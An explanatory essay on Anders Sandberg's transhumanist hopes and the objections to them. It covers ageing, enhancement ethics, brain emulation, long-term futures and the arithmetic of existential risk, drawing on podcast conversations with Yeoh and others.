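Yeoh had a separate reason for not worrying too much about misuse. People have had terrifying capabilities for a long time, he said, and those who wanted to do harm could have done far more in the past ten or twenty years than they did. He thinks the complicated reasons for their restraint should still hold.

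The reassuring record so far may be a poor guide to a world in which skill is easy to acquire. Suppose that one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale and one in 100,000 has the skill to do it. In a world of eight billion people, 8,000 have the wish. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.08, so we would expect years without a catastrophe. If AI gives the skill to one person in a thousand, the expected number rises to eight, even though nobody has become more malicious. Yeoh could reply that the wish and the skill are related, because people with the patience to master biology seldom want to commit mass murder, but that protection depends on the skill being slow to acquire.

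## Why does Sandberg hope for a long and transformed human future?

Sandberg is a transhumanist. He once chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association, according to the podcast episode *WBE History and Overview*. In an interview that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, he describes himself as an extropian, a kind of transhumanist. Extropians believe in open-ended improvement of people and their societies. Sandberg has defended these hopes in papers and interviews for years.

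### Slowing ageing

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every seven or eight years, so a treatment that kept people biologically seven years younger would roughly halve their risk at every age. The risks of cancer, heart disease and dementia rise with age in a similar way, so the treatment would reduce all three. Curing a single disease does much less, because an 85-year-old who escapes cancer still has an old heart. Olshansky, Perry, Miller and Butler called the benefit of slowing ageing the longevity dividend, in a paper that 80,000 Hours put on the reading list for its interview with Sandberg. The same list includes a proposal by Barzilai and colleagues to test metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, against ageing in general.

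Ending ageing would not make anyone immortal, because accidents and infections would still kill people. If everyone kept a young adult's risk of death, about 1 in 2,000 a year, half of them would still be alive after about 1,400 years.

Many people feel that a lifespan of around eighty years is about right. In 2021 Sandberg talked to Hear This Idea about the reversal test, a tool for examining such feelings that Bostrom and Ord proposed in 2006. Someone applying it who thinks longer lives would be bad would ask whether shorter ones would be good. If cutting the average to sixty would also be bad, they need to explain why the present figure is the best one. One possible explanation is that pensions, careers and marriages have developed around present lifespans, but that is mainly a reason to lengthen lives gradually.

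A harder objection is that death removes people who would never step aside. Yeoh's guest in *Kanjun Qiu* (2023), who runs an AI research company, raised a version of it. Qiu thinks that Western culture underrates death, and that science suffers because old institutions can't die. She also mentioned a study suggesting that a near-total tax on estates would remove much inequality, because the largest fortunes build up over generations. If the owners never died, the tax would never fall due. Yeoh replied that Britain's landowners have been among its richest people for about a thousand years. His example partly weakens the objection, because those landowners all died and their families kept the land, so inheritance law seems to have mattered more than lifespan.

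Rulers are a more worrying case, and Sandberg tried to model it for 80,000 Hours by asking what would happen if the best and the worst people could both live forever. Suppose a dictator has a 5 percent chance of being overthrown each year and a 3 percent chance of dying. His reign will last 12.5 years on average, or 20 if he cannot die. If the chance of overthrow is only 0.5 percent, being unable to die raises the average from about 29 years to 200. Longer lives would therefore help the most secure tyrants most, and Sandberg already fears a surveillance state that nobody can escape. This is a reason to limit terms of office, though the rulers who most need limits are the least likely to accept them.

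The other common worry is that access to longevity treatments will be unequal. Yeoh told Qiu that thinkers of the 1850s expected it to be hard to grow the economy and easy to share the gains, and that the opposite happened. Some medicines, such as metformin, do become cheap, but Yeoh's reading of history is a reason not to assume that every longevity treatment will.

### Who decides what counts as an enhancement?

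Doctors usually distinguish treatment, which restores normal function, from enhancement, which goes beyond it. Disability scholars question what "normal" means. Yeoh discussed this with Dan Goodley, a professor of disability studies at Sheffield, who criticises idealising able bodies and minds and stresses how much all people depend on each other. On the social model of disability, a wheelchair user's main problem may be a building without a lift, in which case a transhumanist who thinks first of better legs is trying to improve the wrong thing.

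Past attempts to improve humanity also give disabled people reason to be suspicious. The writer Joanne Limburg told Yeoh about Adelheid Bloch, a mostly non-speaking young woman whom the Nazis murdered after officials classed her as unworthy of life.

Sandberg's answer is morphological freedom, his term in a 2001 essay for the right to change one's own body, including the right to refuse any change. This right separates his position sharply from state eugenics. It also fits the experience of the theatre maker Sophie Woolley, who went deaf and later regained hearing through a cochlear implant. She talked with Yeoh about being a cyborg and belonging to both Deaf and hearing culture.

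The right protects Woolley better than it protects a deaf baby, whose parents must make the choice. If nearly all parents choose implants, fewer people will learn sign language, and those who decline implants will have fewer people to talk to. Refusing then becomes harder, even though nobody forces them to accept. Sandberg describes the same process in firms that adopt AI advisers because their competitors have, so it is surprising that he relies so much on individual choice here.

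### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation would transform people far more than any drug. Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. The aim is to copy a brain's structure so closely that the software behaves as the original would. This would require good models of the brain's parts but no theory of intelligence. That is a large advantage if Yeoh guessed correctly that people understand less than half of how the brain works, perhaps only 10 or 20 percent.

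A laboratory would first preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. This process would destroy the original. The roadmap suggests a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. At one byte per point, a scan of one cubic millimetre would take up about 800,000 gigabytes. A human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres, so the whole scan would take up about a billion terabytes.

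Software would then trace every fibre, locate the connections and estimate each connection's strength from its appearance. Finally, a computer would run the resulting model with a simulated body and surroundings, because a brain without senses would not work normally.

The necessary computing power depends on how much biological detail matters:

| What the model includes | Operations per second |
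|---|---|
| Simplified neurons that send signals to each other | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron's branches | 10²² |
| The neuron's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ |

Most people at the workshop expected the answer to fall in this range. The fastest supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ in 2022, so computing power no longer rules out the simplest version.

Scanning and tracing are much further behind. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another team built a simple simulation from the map and correctly predicted which neurons trigger feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Machine learning did most of the tracing for the fly, but people still spent about 33 years of combined labour correcting it. A human brain has about 600,000 times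 as many neurons as the fly's, so correcting its map at the same rate would take 20 million person-years. The project therefore depends on software whose output needs far less correction.

Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they still could not derive all its behaviour from the diagram. The wiring alone doesn't show how strong each connection is, or how chemical signals change that strength from moment to moment.

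Even a perfect emulation would not settle whether the person had survived or had died and left behind a convincing copy. Sandberg has also worried about the welfare of the copies. In a 2014 paper on the ethics of emulation, he proposed that researchers assume an emulated animal can feel whatever the original could and treat it accordingly, for example by giving an emulated mouse painkillers.

### Grand futures

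Sandberg hopes for much more than longer lives and copied minds. He has spent years on a book about what he calls "grand futures", the largest and best futures that physics would allow civilisation. According to 80,000 Hours, the book is about the question "How good could the future be?" and what people would have to do to get there. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that by July 2025 the manuscript had reached about 1,400 pages and he had set it aside to write another book.

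In one future that Sandberg described to 80,000 Hours, modest by his standards, humanity ends existential risk, learns to build things atom by atom, masters biotechnology and lives sustainably. Earth could stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. At 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than now, that would allow 10¹⁷ more people, or about 12 million for every person alive today. Space would allow far more people. In a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's energy output could launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy still within reach.

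Such a future would need more than size to be good. Hear This Idea asked Sandberg in 2023 whether diversity is valuable in itself in a grand future. The Foresight Institute titled its interview with him after a "post-human coral reef", which suggests many kinds of beings living side by side. Qiu offered Yeoh a thought experiment from her co-founder, in which a merchant lives near another star a hundred thousand years from now. In one version he knows his ancestors came from Earth, and in the other nobody remembers. Qiu felt the first life had more meaning but could not say why. If the two merchants are equally happy, adding up happiness cannot explain the difference.

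Sandberg's hopes are also why he is so cautious, because the more a good future could contain, the more we would lose through extinction. If 10¹⁷ people could still live, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 100 billion lives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years.

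That conclusion conflicts with the case for ending ageing. For a 70-year-old, even a 20-year delay in longevity research may be fatal. A transhumanist who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has a reason to hurry, while a longtermist has a reason to wait until the technology is safe. Sandberg sympathises with both positions. Cryonics, which he has chosen for himself, would ease the conflict if it worked, because people who died during the delay could be revived later.

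### Why the risk has to fall

A long future is very unlikely if the yearly risk of extinction stays the same. Spencer Greenberg made this point to Toby Ord on the podcast Clearer Thinking, using a risk of 1 percent a year. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t.

| Yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
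| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction leaves humanity only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk instead starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 percent, because most of the danger comes in the first few centuries.

This arithmetic also limits how much safety work today can achieve. If the risk stays at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and removing all the danger from the coming century would add only about 100 more. If the risk instead drops to one in a million a year after this century, removing the century's danger would add about 95,000 years. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this kind of reasoning against longtermists who think the risk is very high, because their case for acting now depends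 on the danger being temporary. Sandberg's case for caution therefore relies on his optimism, since protecting the far future is worth much more if later generations can keep themselves safe.

Humanity might survive for a long time by spreading out, so that no single disaster could reach everyone, or by becoming wiser. The Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on the Value of the Future* opens by comparing humanity to an immature teenager. Most teenagers survive and grow more careful, but we have no comparable record for civilisations, and new technology may create dangers as fast as experience removes old ones.

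Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods reject more of this outlook in their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), which they discussed on the feminism and technology podcast The Good Robot. They object that writers on existential risk speak of humanity as a whole and neglect how much more danger some communities already face, and they object to the transhumanism that often accompanies the subject. Extinction would kill the most vulnerable along with everyone else, as a defender can answer, but a government would still have to decide how to divide its money between a remote danger to everyone and a flood that threatens one coast this year.

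The second objection points to a problem in the definition of existential risk, which includes losing the chance of a good long-term future, because someone has to decide what "good" means. Bostrom has counted permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive. By that standard, a peaceful world that chose to stay at today's level of technology forever would be a disaster, though many of its inhabitants would disagree. Sandberg's interest in diversity helps address this objection, since a varied future could include communities that don't want any of his enhancements, as long as the others leave them alone.

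### Would you bet the world?

Yeoh himself objects to expected value, the calculation that makes enormous futures count for so much. He asked Qiu to imagine a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so someone who strictly maximizes expected value would always play another round. After ten rounds, expected value has risen by about 22 percent, but the chance that the world still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 percent. The average rises only because a world that survives all ten rounds is worth 1,024 times as much as it was at the start.

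In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a similar bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to longtermist causes. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly, with some caveats. FTX collapsed that November, two months before Yeoh released his conversation with Qiu.

The usual fix is to assume that each gain matters less than the one before. It dates from the St Petersburg paradox, which Yeoh also mentioned. A casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays two dollars if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. The puzzle disappears if extra money matters less and less, and a similar rule can justify refusing to bet the world. Yeoh calls this a fudge, because people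 adjust the values until they get the answer they already wanted.

He thinks the problem is more fundamental, and cites the philosopher Larry Temkin. Expected value requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Temkin doubts that this always holds for moral choices. Most people would prefer a year of agony to three years of slightly milder pain, and those three years to nine that are slightly milder still. After enough steps, the choice is between a year of agony and a vast stretch of mild itching, and nearly everyone prefers the itching. If all these judgements are right, no single numerical scale can rank the options. Yeoh said that most thinkers now agree with Temkin, but this is an overstatement, because many philosophers would sooner give up one of the judgements.

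Yeoh also thinks the method leaves out whatever nobody can measure, especially art. He told Qiu about a white Texan lawyer who heard genius in Louis Armstrong's playing and went on to fight for racial equality, an effect no funder could have estimated in advance. Yeoh seems to have meant Charles Black, who worked on the case that ended legal school segregation in America.

Very little of this counts against Sandberg's caution. Each round of the bet carries a 49 percent chance of the outcome he most wants to prevent, so refusing it fits his priorities. He also told Policy Punchline that there are reasons to think existential risk is bad that don't depend on adding up consequences. One such reason might be that extinction would betray the generations who built what we inherited. He has also discussed with Hear This Idea what virtues a civilisation should have, and a prudent civilisation would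 not gamble with its existence, however good the average payoff.

Yeoh's objection does apply to the argument from the size of the future. If nobody can put the value of art, memory and happiness on one scale, then multiplying 10¹⁷ possible lives by one in a million doesn't prove that safety research should come before nearly everything else. Sandberg would still have a case for safety research without counting those lives. Lowering the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the people alive now, which would justify a large budget but leave money for hospitals and theatres. Yeoh could probably accept that, since he told Qiu that longtermists overrate existential risk and everyone else underrates it.
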